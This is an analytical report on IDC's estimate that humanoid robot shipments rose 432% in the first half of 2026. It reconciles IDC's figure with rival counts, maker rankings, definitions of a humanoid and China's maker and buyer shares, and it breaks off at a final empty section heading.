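# The 432% rise in humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026

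## What the 432% figure counts and how it is calculated

International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm, estimates that companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, 432.1% more than in the same period of 2025. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) published the fullest text of IDC's findings on 29 September 2026. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gave a short English version the same day, and *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), on the car-industry news site Gasgoo, repeated the figure on 9 October.

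A humanoid robot has a roughly human upper body, with a torso, a head and two arms. Many counts include robots that roll on wheels as well as those that walk on legs. Universities and companies have built humanoids in small numbers for decades, but sales in the thousands are recent. IDC put 2025 shipments at about 18,000, up about 508% on 2024, according to *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026). That growth implies about 3,000 shipments in 2024 (18,000 ÷ 6.08). On these counts, makers shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

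The table lists IDC's other headline numbers for the half-year. Most are in ITHome's text, but the Chinese makers' share and the average price come from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* by the technology journalist Koetsier (2026).

| Measure | First half of 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue | over $740 million | up 322.7% on a year earlier |
| Average price | just under $30,000 | about $37,000 a year earlier |
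| Share of shipments made by Chinese firms | about 95% | |
| Shipments to buyers in China | over 19,000, or 77.9% of the world total | up 426.3% on a year earlier |
| Share going to research and education, performances and government data-collection centres | 69% | 83.8% in all of 2025 |
| Forecast for world shipments in 2030 | over 750,000 | about 50% above IDC's previous forecast |

A data-collection centre is a site, often publicly funded, where people operate robots to record movements for training AI models.

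### What counts as one robot

IDC's count covers robots that vary widely in form and size. Tarre describes the category as robots in human-like or semi-human form, and it includes wheeled models. Two-legged models brought in 66.3% of market revenue in 2025, which by subtraction leaves about a third for wheeled and any other types. Zhang (2026), in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*, reports that IDC calls a humanoid full-size if it is at least 1.5 metres tall. Smaller humanoids range from child-sized research machines to cheap models that, according to ITHome, Chinese makers have begun to sell online to families for children's education and companionship.

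Each of these adds one unit to the total, so a factory robot and a companion toy with a torso, head and two arms count equally toward the 432% if both meet IDC's definition. A single company's shipments can also vary in size. AgiBot, the Shanghai firm that leads IDC's ranking and is also known as Zhiyuan, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, of which 1,300 were full-size, according to IDC figures in CGTN (2026), so about three-quarters were not full-size.

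A shipment is a robot delivered to a customer. Robots that customers have ordered but not received do not count. Tarre reports that IDC estimated cumulative orders at more than 35,000 by the end of 2025, about twice the year's deliveries. Robots that a maker keeps for its own use do not count either. Tesla's humanoid was still in internal testing in 2025, and IDC listed it separately from the makers with shipments. A delivered robot counts whether it works daily in a factory or sits in a university storeroom.

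Some makers now offer robots as a service, which complicates the count. The customer pays by the month or by the task, and someone else owns the machine. IDC's free publications describe this trend but don't explain whether a rented robot counts as shipped when it leaves the factory, when a leasing company buys it, or at all.

The coverage also uses "share" in two senses. A country's maker share is the percentage of world shipments made by its firms, and its buyer share is the percentage delivered to customers there. A Chinese-made robot delivered to a German laboratory counts toward China's maker share of about 95% but not its buyer share of 77.9%. TechNode's English summary conflated the two when it applied the 77.9% figure to robots that China "shipped".

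Average price is market revenue divided by units shipped. The Turkish newspaper article *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (Yeniçağ, 2026) gives it as $29,600, which is exactly $740 million divided by 25,000. This average falls when makers cut prices or when small, cheap models make up a larger share of shipments.

### How IDC arrives at its count

Few companies in this market publish audited figures. Unitree, the second-largest maker in IDC's ranking, listed its shares in August 2026, and Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gives its revenue as nearly 1.7 billion yuan in 2025 and about 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Many of its rivals are private and don't have to publish accounts. There are also no customs or registration records from which humanoids could be counted, as cars can be from their registrations.

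A research firm counting shipments usually builds its total maker by maker. It starts with company announcements, checks them against any available filings and known prices, questions makers, suppliers and buyers, and estimates the rest. Each step requires judgement, so the result can differ from a company's own figure. In January 2026, Unitree announced that it had shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but IDC ranked it second that year, behind AgiBot with about 5,200. CGTN reported the two claims side by side. They cannot both be true under the same definition of a shipped humanoid, and neither Unitree nor IDC has explained the difference.

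The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, instead sends makers a questionnaire that includes its definition of a humanoid robot. It collected data for 2025 between the start of February and 9 March 2026. The IFR promises never to publish company rankings, whereas IDC publishes rankings that makers advertise. Makers may find it easier to answer candidly on the IFR's terms, but its survey misses any maker that does not reply.

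The humanoid numbers are part of IDC's Worldwide Annual Humanoid Robotics Tracker. IDC makes only an outline of its method available for free. A reseller's page for the guide to IDC's categories shows that the firm sorts robots by mode of action, size, consumer or commercial use, region and industry, and that it defines units, average selling price and exchange rates. The definitions and the methodology section are in a 16-page document that costs $7,500. A reader of the press coverage therefore cannot check whether there is a minimum height or price, how IDC treats rentals, or how wide a margin of error it sees. The free text accompanying the 25,000 figure gives no margin of error.

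IDC says in its sales material that a team in China tracks about 90% of world humanoid shipments maker by maker. It also says there that robotics data are fragmented and lack a standard benchmark. If the 90% holds for the first half of 2026, the remaining 10% of the total, some 2,500 robots, comes from a looser estimate. On its sales page about "physical AI", its term for AI built into machines, IDC lists humanoids under an annual tracker and reserves its quarterly one for household products such as robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. The half-year figure is therefore an interim reading from a yearly product, and IDC may well revise it when the full-year count comes out.

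The newspaper Yeniçağ lists ten companies with IDC's approximate counts for the half-year: AgiBot 8,600, Unitree 5,000, Booster Robotics 1,000, UBTech 900, Leju 460, Galbot 400, Astribot 340, Fourier 320, Galaxea 260, and the American firm Figure AI with some tens. These add up to about 17,300, which leaves roughly 7,700 robots, or 31% of the total, without a named maker (a calculation). The newspaper treats the list as the world's ten largest makers, but that can hardly be right. If Figure AI ranked tenth with fewer than 100 robots, at least 77 more companies, each smaller still, would be needed to supply the remainder.

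A likelier explanation is that the list leaves out some large makers. Tarre reports that, by IDC's count, Songyan Dynamics shipped around 1,000 humanoids in 2025 and Zhongqing Robotics between 400 and 1,000, but neither is in Yeniçağ's list. Sellers of small consumer robots may account for more of the gap. Dividing AgiBot's 8,600 robots by its reported 35% share gives a world total of about 24,600, close to the headline figure, so nothing here suggests that the total is wrong. But outsiders can trace only about two-thirds of the 25,000 to particular companies.

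### Working the growth rate

ITHome's text of the findings gives the growth rate but not the number of robots shipped in the first half of 2025. A rise of 432.1% adds 4.321 times the old figure to the original, so the new figure is 5.321 times the old one. Dividing the 2026 figure of 25,000 by 5.321 gives about 4,700 robots for the first half of 2025.

Other firms' counts support a base of that size. Smart Analytics Global, a smaller research firm, put shipments in the first half of 2025 at about 5,100, according to TechNode (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) reported growth of nearly 300% to more than 22,000 robots, which implies a base of about 5,500. IDC's base is the lowest of the three, which partly explains its higher growth rate. With a base of 5,100, IDC's count of 25,000 would be a 390% rise.

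By IDC's count, makers shipped 18,000 robots in 2025. If they shipped 4,700 of those by the end of June, they shipped about 13,300 between July and December. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were then 88% higher than in the previous six months.

| Half-year | Robots shipped | Change on the half-year before | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | about 4,700 (calculated) | | |
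| July to December 2025 | about 13,300 (calculated) | +183% (calculated) | |
| January to June 2026 | nearly 25,000 (IDC) | +88% (calculated) | +432.1% (IDC) |

The calculated figures are approximate because they are based on "nearly 25,000" and "about 18,000". If shipments in the first half of 2026 were 24,500 rather than 25,000, the rise from the previous half-year would be 83%.

Both growth rates are correct. Shipments grew by a factor of 2.83 in the second half of 2025 and 1.88 in the first half of 2026, which multiply to 5.32, a 432% increase over the full year. The larger growth factor was in the second half of 2025, so much of the rise that the headline seems to place in early 2026 happened before then.

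The 88% rise from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026 is a better guide to the recent pace. Two consecutive half-years at that rate would multiply shipments by about 3.5 (1.88 × 1.88), compared with 5.3 for the headline figure. The growth rate has therefore slowed, as usually happens once the starting number is no longer very small. But the increase in the number of robots shipped was still larger in the first half of 2026, at about 11,700, than in the second half of 2025, at about 8,600.

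Statisticians still have good reason to prefer the comparison with a year earlier, because it compares January to June with the same months, so holidays, budget years and year-end deliveries affect both figures alike. If public buyers in China tend to take delivery before the end of December, the second half of 2025 was stronger than the underlying trend, and the 88% figure understates the growth since then. Three half-years of data are too few to show whether this seasonal pattern exists.

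The next year-on-year figure will also depend on its base, which is shipments in the second half of 2025. If makers ship another 25,000 robots in the second half of 2026, no more than in the first, shipments will still be up 88% on a year earlier. Another 432.1% rise would require about 70,800 robots in those six months (both figures are calculations).

### Whether IDC has restated 2025

The 88% is based on two figures that IDC published months apart, a 2025 total from January 2026 and a growth rate from September. If IDC revised the total in between, the subtraction mixes old and new data.

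IDC may have revised its 2025 figures. In an account of its May and June 2026 conferences in China, IDC (2026) wrote that the global humanoid robotics market grew 800% in 2025. It had earlier reported 508%. The account gives no number of robots, and it is unclear whether "market" refers to robots or dollars.

If the 800% refers to robots, IDC must have changed its count for either 2024 or 2025. It may have lowered the 2024 count from about 3,000 to about 2,000, in which case the 2025 total stays at 18,000 and the half-year figures above still hold. Or it may have kept the 2024 count and raised the 2025 count to about 26,600. Makers would then have shipped about 21,900 robots in the second half of 2025, and shipments would have nearly levelled off by the start of 2026, rising 14% from that half to the next instead of 88% (all calculated figures).

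Most of the evidence supports a 2025 total of about 18,000 robots rather than 26,600. Tarre gives IDC's 2025 figures for 15 makers, some as round numbers and some as ranges. By this report's calculation, they add up to between 15,000 and 19,500, which is consistent with 18,000 but about 7,000 short of 26,600 even at the top of the range. In April 2026, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) put 2025 shipments at more than 18,000 and forecast 510,000 for 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year. That rate matches a starting figure of 18,000, whereas growth from 26,600 would be about 80% a year.

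IDC also uses these percentages loosely on its promotional pages. Its physical AI page still describes the 508% figure for humanoids in 2025 as growth in revenue, while Tarre and Zhang both report it as growth in shipments. The 800% figure may be a similar mistake, or it may measure something else.

The revenue figures imply an odd swing in the average price. IDC put revenue for all of 2025 at about $440 million, and its September figures imply about $175 million for the first half. That leaves $265 million for the 13,300 robots of the second half, which works out to about $20,000 each. The average would then have dropped from $37,000 to $20,000 and risen to $29,600 within a year. A temporary rise in sales of cheap small models in late 2025 could explain the dip, as could an unannounced change to the 2025 revenue figures. The count of about 18,000 robots is still the best available, and the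 shipment calculation doesn't need to be redone, but the 88% is less certain than the 432.1%, which IDC calculated from its own data.

### How much of the rise came from AgiBot

World shipments grew by about 20,300 robots between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, by this report's calculation. AgiBot shipped over 8,600 robots in the first half of 2026, which Chinese reports describe as roughly tenfold growth. If the growth was exactly tenfold, AgiBot shipped about 860 robots a year earlier, and its increase of about 7,700 was 38% of the world's increase.

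The tenfold figure deserves some caution. Ziniu News' *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%* (2026) and World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) present it as part of IDC's findings, in almost the same words. But Hu (2026), in *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树*, reports that AgiBot gave the figure on 30 September, along with the 8,600 robots and a claim to more than 45% of the Chinese market. Dividing all of AgiBot's shipments by the 19,000 robots delivered in China gives that share, which is correct only if AgiBot exported almost none of its robots.

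The estimate of AgiBot's share of the increase depends little on the exact multiple, because AgiBot's starting point was small. If the company had shipped nothing in the first half of 2025, its share would be 42%. The count by Smart Analytics Global, which Hu also reports, provides a lower limit. It shows Unitree shipping more than AgiBot in the first half of 2025, and Unitree's own figure works out at about 2,200. If AgiBot shipped nearly that many, its share would be a little under a third. AgiBot therefore accounted for between three and four of every ten additional robots (all figures are calculated).

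The rest of the industry also grew quickly. If the tenfold figure for AgiBot is accurate, shipments by all other makers rose from about 3,800 to about 16,400, or by some 327%. AgiBot's more recent growth is closer to everyone else's. IDC credits it with 5,200 robots in 2025, and subtracting 860 for the first half leaves about 4,300 for the second. Its shipments therefore doubled in the first half of 2026 from the previous half-year, while those of all other makers together rose by about 83%. These growth rates are this report's calculations and depend on the tenfold claim.

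## Why other counts range from 19,100 to more than 40,000

At least five other organisations have published totals for the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 robots, a rise of 272% according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan put the total at 36,000, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Dominate Global Humanoid Robot Revenue Ranking, Frost & Sullivan Says* (2026).

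Two Chinese groups published higher totals than IDC for Chinese makers alone. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance reported over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, an industry body, put shipments from China at over 40,000, or 97% of the world total (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The world total would then be above 41,000.

| Publisher | Date in 2026 | Robots | Growth on a year earlier | Scope |
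|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 10 August | about 19,100 | 272% | world |
| Counterpoint Research | 20 August | over 22,000 | nearly 300% | world |
| IDC | 29 September | nearly 25,000 | 432.1% | world; legged and wheeled, full-size and small |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | by 21 August | over 30,000 | not given | Chinese makers; legged and wheeled, all sizes |
| Frost & Sullivan | 29 September | 36,000 | not given | world; includes small educational robots |
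| Committee of 100 | 20 August | over 40,000 | not given | shipments from China; method undisclosed |

The two Chinese groups' totals are the hardest to check. Despite its name, the alliance is a new-media account, according to HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. The alliance bases its estimates on company announcements, past production and market information. The Committee of 100 did not disclose how it counted shipments, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

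### UBTECH's 15,202 small robots

The largest identifiable cause of the spread is UBTECH's small robots. The Shenzhen company sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up 268.3%, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Only 921 were full-size. The other 15,202 exceed every research firm's count of AgiBot's shipments.

The company's accounts indicate what these robots are. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists humanoid revenue on two lines. One is for full-size "embodied intelligent" robots, whose AI lets them perceive and act on their surroundings. The other is for "non-embodied" humanoids, and the announcement describes two products under it. AI Wukong comes in versions for early-childhood education, live streaming and universities. Yanshee is a desktop humanoid for teaching AI in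 primary schools and vocational colleges.

The non-embodied line brought in 32.7 million yuan, 88% of it from consumer sales. The line's total revenue works out to about 2,150 yuan (roughly $315) for each of the 15,202 robots. The average price must be a little lower, because the line also includes services.

UBTECH's growth rates imply that it sold about 4,330 of these robots in the first half of 2025. Unit sales therefore rose about 250%, but revenue from them rose only 21.9%. The average revenue per robot fell by about two-thirds, which suggests that much of the growth came from cheaper models.

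IDC evidently leaves these robots out. Yeniçağ reports IDC's count for UBTECH as about 900, close to the 921 full-size robots in the accounts. Counterpoint gives UBTECH 4.4% of the market, or about 1,000 robots. 钛媒体's *上半年中国人形机器人出货量全球占比超97%*, a Chinese news item, reports that Smart Analytics Global puts UBTECH's share at 4%, or roughly 760 robots.

Counts for 2025 differ in the same way. IT Brief UK reports that IDC placed UBTECH among the makers that shipped between 400 and 1,000 humanoids that year. UBTECH itself reported selling 1,079 full-size humanoids, and Gasgoo's *UBTECH 2025 "Report Card"* gives 12,759 for the non-embodied models.

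Frost & Sullivan, by contrast, counts both kinds. It credits UBTECH with 13,838 robots in 2025, according to HK01's *沙利文2026全球人形機械人報告* (2026), and that is the sum of 1,079 and 12,759. For the first half of 2026, it counts all 16,123. The 15,202 small robots make up 42% of the units in Frost & Sullivan's world total but less than 1% of the revenue.

### Do the small robots explain the gap?

If UBTECH's small robots account for most of the difference, including or excluding them consistently should bring the totals closer together. Subtracting them from Frost & Sullivan's 36,000 leaves about 20,800, which is between the Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint totals. Adding them to IDC's 25,000 gives about 40,200, close to the Committee of 100's figure.

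The second match is weaker than it looks. The Committee's figure covers only shipments from China, so it should be compared with the 95% of IDC's total that Chinese firms made. Adding UBTECH's small robots to those gives about 39,000, slightly short of the Committee's "over 40,000". The Committee presented its figure on 20 August, eight days before UBTECH published its results. It may have received UBTECH's numbers privately or reached a similar total in another way.

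Frost & Sullivan counted 35,000 robots in 2025. Excluding UBTECH's 12,759 small robots leaves about 22,200, which is about 4,200 more than IDC's count of 18,000. For the first half of 2026, Frost & Sullivan's adjusted count is about 4,200 lower than IDC's.

| Period | Frost & Sullivan | Without UBTECH's small robots (calculated) | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 35,000 | about 22,200 | about 18,000 |
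| January to June 2026 | 36,000 | about 20,800 | nearly 25,000 |
| Eighteen months together | 71,000 | about 43,000 | about 43,000 |

Over the eighteen months, the two counts agree almost exactly. That would happen if both firms counted much the same robots, but Frost & Sullivan counted about 4,200 of them in 2025 and IDC counted those in 2026. The totals are so heavily rounded that some of the agreement must be luck, and other differences could be cancelling out. Still, the small robots explain most of the gap between Frost & Sullivan and IDC.

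Height alone doesn't decide which robots count. Counterpoint includes small humanoids in its total and describes them, chiefly AgiBot's X series and Unitree's G1, as the mainstay of performance and research use. IDC has a category for small and medium two-legged robots, and the cheap companion humanoids it reports for families sound much like UBTECH's Wukong. IDC must therefore include some small robots and exclude others, perhaps according to what they can do.

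The definition of a humanoid robot matters more as cheap models become more common. UBTECH's small robots alone equal about 61% of IDC's world total, so a modest change in the definition could change the count by more than any factory-robot maker grows in a year.

### Where the research firms disagree about makers

Smart Analytics Global, Counterpoint and IDC all leave out UBTECH's small robots, so those robots cannot explain the differences between their counts. The table compares the three firms' counts for five makers. IDC's figures are those in Yeniçağ's list, and Koetsier gives the same numbers for AgiBot and Unitree.

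| Maker | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint Research | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 8,400 | 9,700 | 8,600 |
| Unitree | 5,900 | over 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Galbot | about 950 (from share) | over 1,100 | 400 |
| UBTECH | about 760 (from share) | about 1,000 (from share) | 900 |
| Leju | about 570 (from share) | 650 | 460 |
| All other makers (calculated) | about 2,500 | about 3,100 | about 9,600 |
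| Total | about 19,100 | over 22,000 | nearly 25,000 |

IDC has the highest total of the three but the lowest counts for Unitree, Galbot and Leju. It counts about 15,400 robots from the five makers together, compared with Counterpoint's 19,400. IDC's total is higher only because it counts about 9,600 robots from other makers, three times as many as Counterpoint does.

The 2025 counts differed in a similar way. The research firm Omdia put world shipments at about 13,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), some 5,000 fewer than IDC. Omdia counted 5,168 shipments from AgiBot and IDC counted about 5,200, so almost all of the difference came from other makers.

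IDC's 2025 figures also help identify makers missing from Yeniçağ's list. IT Brief UK names several that each shipped more than 100 humanoids that year, including Magic Atom, Xingdong Era and the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre. Figure AI shipped only tens of robots in each period, but may be on the list because it is the best-known American maker.

Those mid-sized firms would account for only part of the 7,700-robot gap unless they grew enormously. Small consumer humanoids could make up the rest, but IDC's freely available text doesn't include a number for them.

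UBTECH's unaudited half-year accounts offer one direct check on the accuracy of these counts. The company reported selling 921 full-size robots. IDC's figure of 900 is the closest, while Counterpoint's is about 7% too high and Smart Analytics Global's is about 17% too low. But the other two firms published before UBTECH released its results, whereas IDC published a month after and could have used the company's number.

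Counts can differ widely for companies that publish no accounts, such as Galbot. Counterpoint's count for Galbot is nearly three times IDC's. Galbot makes wheeled robots with two arms, some of which work in automated pharmacies and shop kiosks. Neither Counterpoint nor IDC has explained its figure, but they may differ on when such a robot counts as shipped, particularly if Galbot or a partner still owns it.

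### Output, shipments and sales

Makers often announce how many robots they have built, and these figures can be mistaken for shipments. Unitree's listing prospectus shows the difference for 2025. According to 廖, the company built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales.

The 205 robots that Unitree built but did not ship could have been in a warehouse, in testing or in use at the company. Another 296 had shipped but did not yet count as sales, in some cases because the customer had not yet accepted them. Unitree's total for the same year therefore varies by nearly 10%, depending on whether someone counts robots built, shipped or sold.

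The prospectus may also partly explain the dispute, reported by CGTN, over whether AgiBot or Unitree came first in 2025. If IDC's count for Unitree was closer to booked sales than to shipments, the two companies were almost level. That would not fully account for the ranking, since 5,215 is still slightly above Omdia's 5,168 for AgiBot, but a small change in definition could reverse the order.

#### AgiBot's 15,000 robots

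AgiBot's cumulative output reached 5,000 robots at the end of 2025, 10,000 in late March 2026 and 15,000 on 28 June. The company built about 10,000 robots in roughly half a year, or about 5,000 in each quarter. The March figure comes from *中国厂商拿下全球97%人形机器人市场，智元超宇树居第一* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, and the other two come from HK01.

The figure for January to June is probably a little lower. Omdia counted 5,168 AgiBot robots shipped in 2025, so the company must have built at least that many by the end of that year. Subtracting them from 15,000 leaves about 9,800. If AgiBot built 9,800 robots in the half-year, it would have shipped about 86% of them by Smart Analytics Global's count, 88% by IDC's and 99% by Counterpoint's.

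Counterpoint's figure is possible, because AgiBot could also have delivered robots it built in 2025. AgiBot says orders drive its production and that it does not build up large stocks to reach a milestone. But a fast-growing maker usually has more machines in testing and transit at the end of a period than at the start, and AgiBot also needs robots for its own development. The lower counts therefore look more plausible.

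Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) calls the 15,000 machines humanoids, while HK01 and the portal article call them embodied-intelligence robots, a term that can include machines without a human shape. If the 15,000 include such machines, AgiBot's humanoid output was below 9,800, and Counterpoint's count would be harder to reconcile with that output.

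#### Unitree's 18,000 robots

Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (early September 2026) states that Unitree delivered 18,000 two-legged humanoids in the first seven months of the year, which would overturn every ranking if it were right.

The figure of 18,000 for Unitree is inconsistent with the other evidence. Counterpoint, which has the highest estimate for Unitree, counts just over 7,000 robots by the end of June. To reach 18,000, Unitree would have had to deliver nearly 11,000 more in July alone. Frost & Sullivan's total of 36,000 is also too low to include 18,000 from Unitree. Subtracting UBTECH's 16,123 leaves about 19,900 for all other makers, and by the research firms' counts, AgiBot accounts for at least 8,400 of those.

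Unitree's own production statements also suggest a much lower number. The company announced in June that it had built about 11,000 units of one two-legged model by May, counting from the start of production. HK01 reports an estimate that about 5,500 of these were built in the first five months of 2026. The estimate is rough because it subtracts 2025 shipments of all models from the output of one. If the pace held in June, Unitree built about 6,600 in the first half of the year, between the Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint figures and well above IDC's 5,000.

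The 18,000 is more likely a cumulative total to the end of July than a count of seven months of shipments. Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025 and, by Counterpoint's count, about 7,000 in the first half of 2026. That leaves some 5,500 for July and all the years before 2025, yet IDC's figures imply that the whole industry shipped only about 3,000 humanoids in 2024. So either Unitree shipped an exceptional number in July, or the 18,000 includes robots built but not yet delivered.

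#### How a count could reach 40,000

Counting output would also give a total close to the Committee of 100's. All 16,123 of UBTECH's robots, AgiBot's output of about 9,800 and Counterpoint's figure of 7,000 for Unitree add up to about 33,000. IDC's total leaves about 10,500 robots for other makers, or about 9,250 without foreign firms, which made 5% of world shipments. Adding those 9,250 brings the total to about 42,000.

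This is a reconstruction, and the Committee may have used a quite different method. But it shows that a broad definition and the highest available number for each maker can produce a figure above 40,000 without any unreported production.

The alliance's total of over 30,000 is harder to explain. Its later ranking, which HK01 reported after UBTECH's results came out, puts UBTECH first with 16,123 robots. Adding the ranking's output estimates for AgiBot and Unitree brings the three companies' total to about 31,600, before counting any other company in China. The alliance's August total probably did not include all of UBTECH's small robots.

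### How the starting count changes the growth rate

Smart Analytics Global reports growth of 272%, while IDC reports 432.1%. About three-quarters of the difference comes from IDC's higher count for 2026, and the rest from its lower starting figure.

IDC has the highest count of the three firms for 2026 but the lowest for 2025, even though a broader definition should raise both. The maker comparison suggests that IDC may have counted fewer robots from the large makers in 2025, as it does now, which would have made its starting figure low. The smaller makers and consumer models that raise its 2026 total may have hardly been on sale a year earlier.

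Including UBTECH's small robots would raise IDC's count in both years but lower its growth rate. The count for the first half of 2025 would rise from about 4,700 to 9,000, and the count for the first half of 2026 would rise from 25,000 to 40,200. Growth between the two periods would then be about 345% instead of 432%.

The contrast is even sharper at UBTECH, where sales of full-size robots rose 1,946.7% and sales of all humanoids rose 268.3% in the same six months. The full-size figure is so high because UBTECH had sold only about 45 of those robots a year earlier.

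The comparison period also matters, because IDC's figures show faster growth than Counterpoint's over a year but slower growth over six months. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, which it describes as growth of 210%, so its count for 2025 must be about 16,100, with about 5,500 in the first half and 10,600 in the second. By its count, shipments then rose by about 108% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The same calculation with IDC's figures gives 88%.

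Comparing counts from different publishers can produce very different growth rates. A March 2026 report put China's shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400, and the Committee of 100's figure for the first half of 2026 is nearly three times that. 廖 cautions against the comparison because neither report disclosed its counting method. If the Committee included small educational robots and the March report did not, much of the apparent growth comes from using different definitions.

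### How makers use the rankings

Three companies have claimed first place based on different counts. AGIBOT (2026) promotes Counterpoint's ranking on its website. Of the three research firms, Counterpoint has the highest figure for the company. In January, AGIBOT publicised Omdia's ranking for 2025, which gave it 39% of the world market. Its share would have been about 29% of IDC's higher world total.

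UBTECH prefers Frost & Sullivan's ranking, which is by revenue and puts UBTECH first. On 29 September, the day IDC's findings appeared, UBTECH's founder and chief executive, Zhou Jian, posted on social media that the company led the world markets for humanoids overall and for full-size humanoids. IDC counted 900 UBTECH robots, which puts the company behind AgiBot, Unitree and Booster Robotics. UBTECH would still lead in revenue without its small robots, which bring in very little money, but it leads in units only because of them.

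Unitree relied on its own shipment figure for 2025, which the prospectus later supported.

There are also rival claims to first place in full-size humanoids for 2025. Zhang reports that IDC ranked AgiBot first, with 1,300 robots at least 1.5 metres tall. UBTECH claimed first place with 1,079, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). That count includes only robots taller than 1.6 metres and excludes toys and remote-controlled machines. Both companies could be right if enough of AgiBot's robots are no taller than 1.6 metres or fail the other conditions.

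Frost & Sullivan's definition of a full-size humanoid is close to UBTECH's. It sets the same height of 1.6 metres, excludes robots that run by remote control or from fixed programs, and requires enough onboard computing power for 200 trillion operations a second. By this definition, makers sold 5,800 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, 16% of Frost & Sullivan's total. UBTECH sold 921 of them, about a sixth, but earned 26% of the revenue.

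## What the 95% Chinese share measures

According to IDC, Chinese firms made 95% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, and buyers in China received 77.9%. Press reports sometimes swap the two shares.

TechNode wrote that China "shipped" 77.9% of the robots. Taken literally, this means makers in other countries shipped the other 22.1%, or about 5,500 robots. By IDC's count, those makers shipped only about 5%, or 1,250, so the literal reading overstates their shipments by a factor of more than four.

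The mistake probably came from the Chinese wording. ITHome refers to shipments in China's humanoid robot market. World Journal leaves out the word for "market", so its sentence can mean robots from China or robots delivered there. Koetsier and Yeniçağ both make clear that the 78% refers to Chinese customers.

In April, IDC had already put Chinese makers' share of 2025 shipments at 95%. CNN's *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* (Liu, 2026) puts it lower, at 90%, as does Morgan Stanley, according to The Next Web's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*. The lower estimate changes China's share only slightly, but it doubles everyone else's from 5% to 10%.

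Smart Analytics Global puts the Chinese makers' share at more than 97% for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint's figure of 86%, reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, covers only the five largest makers. All five are Chinese, so China's share is at least 86% by Counterpoint's count.

Chinese makers' share of shipments depends little on which robots a research firm includes. Adding UBTECH's 15,202 small educational robots to IDC's count would raise it from 95% to about 97%. Their share of revenue could be lower, because Western robots tend to cost more. *USA boją się chińskich robotów. Zapadła przełomowa decyzja*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that Chinese models often cost less than $16,000 to $20,000, while Western firms charge $50,000 to $100,000. If the 1,250 robots from makers outside China sold at those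 Western prices, they brought in between 8% and 17% of the market's revenue.

### Robots delivered outside China

The two shares give a minimum for Chinese exports. Buyers outside China took about 5,500 robots, and makers outside China shipped about 1,250 in total. Even if all 1,250 went to buyers outside China, Chinese firms supplied the other 4,300 or so, and they supplied more if any of the 1,250 went to buyers in China.

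Chinese firms therefore made at least 77% of the humanoids that customers outside China bought. Their 95% world share is partly due to the size of their home market, but they also lead by a wide margin abroad.

The same calculation works for Smart Analytics Global's figures. TechRepublic reports that the firm attributes more than 85% of demand to Chinese customers.

| First half of 2026 | IDC | Smart Analytics Global |
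|---|---|---|
| World shipments | nearly 25,000 | about 19,100 |
| Chinese makers' share | about 95% | over 97% |
| Chinese buyers' share | 77.9% | over 85% |
| Robots from makers outside China (calculated) | about 1,250 | about 570 |
| Robots delivered outside China (calculated) | about 5,500 | about 2,900 |
| Chinese-made robots delivered outside China, at least (calculated) | about 4,300 | about 2,300 |

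The right-hand column uses exactly 97% and 85% for "over 97%" and "over 85%", so its last three rows are approximate. Even so, IDC counts nearly twice as many robots outside China as the other firm. Robots outside China account for about 45% of the gap between the two firms' world totals, although they are a small part of either total.

According to IDC, world shipments rose 432.1% in a year and shipments to buyers in China rose 426.3%. The share going to buyers in China must therefore have slipped from about 78.8% to 77.9%, while shipments to the rest of the world rose by roughly 454%, from about 1,000 robots to 5,500.

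Shipments to buyers outside China rose 454%, compared with 426% inside China, but they started from only 1,000 robots, so the difference is too small to mean much. Still, demand outside China grew at least as fast as demand inside it, so Chinese public spending cannot fully explain the overall 432% rise. Buyers outside China account for a little over a fifth of the additional robots.

### Testing the export figure

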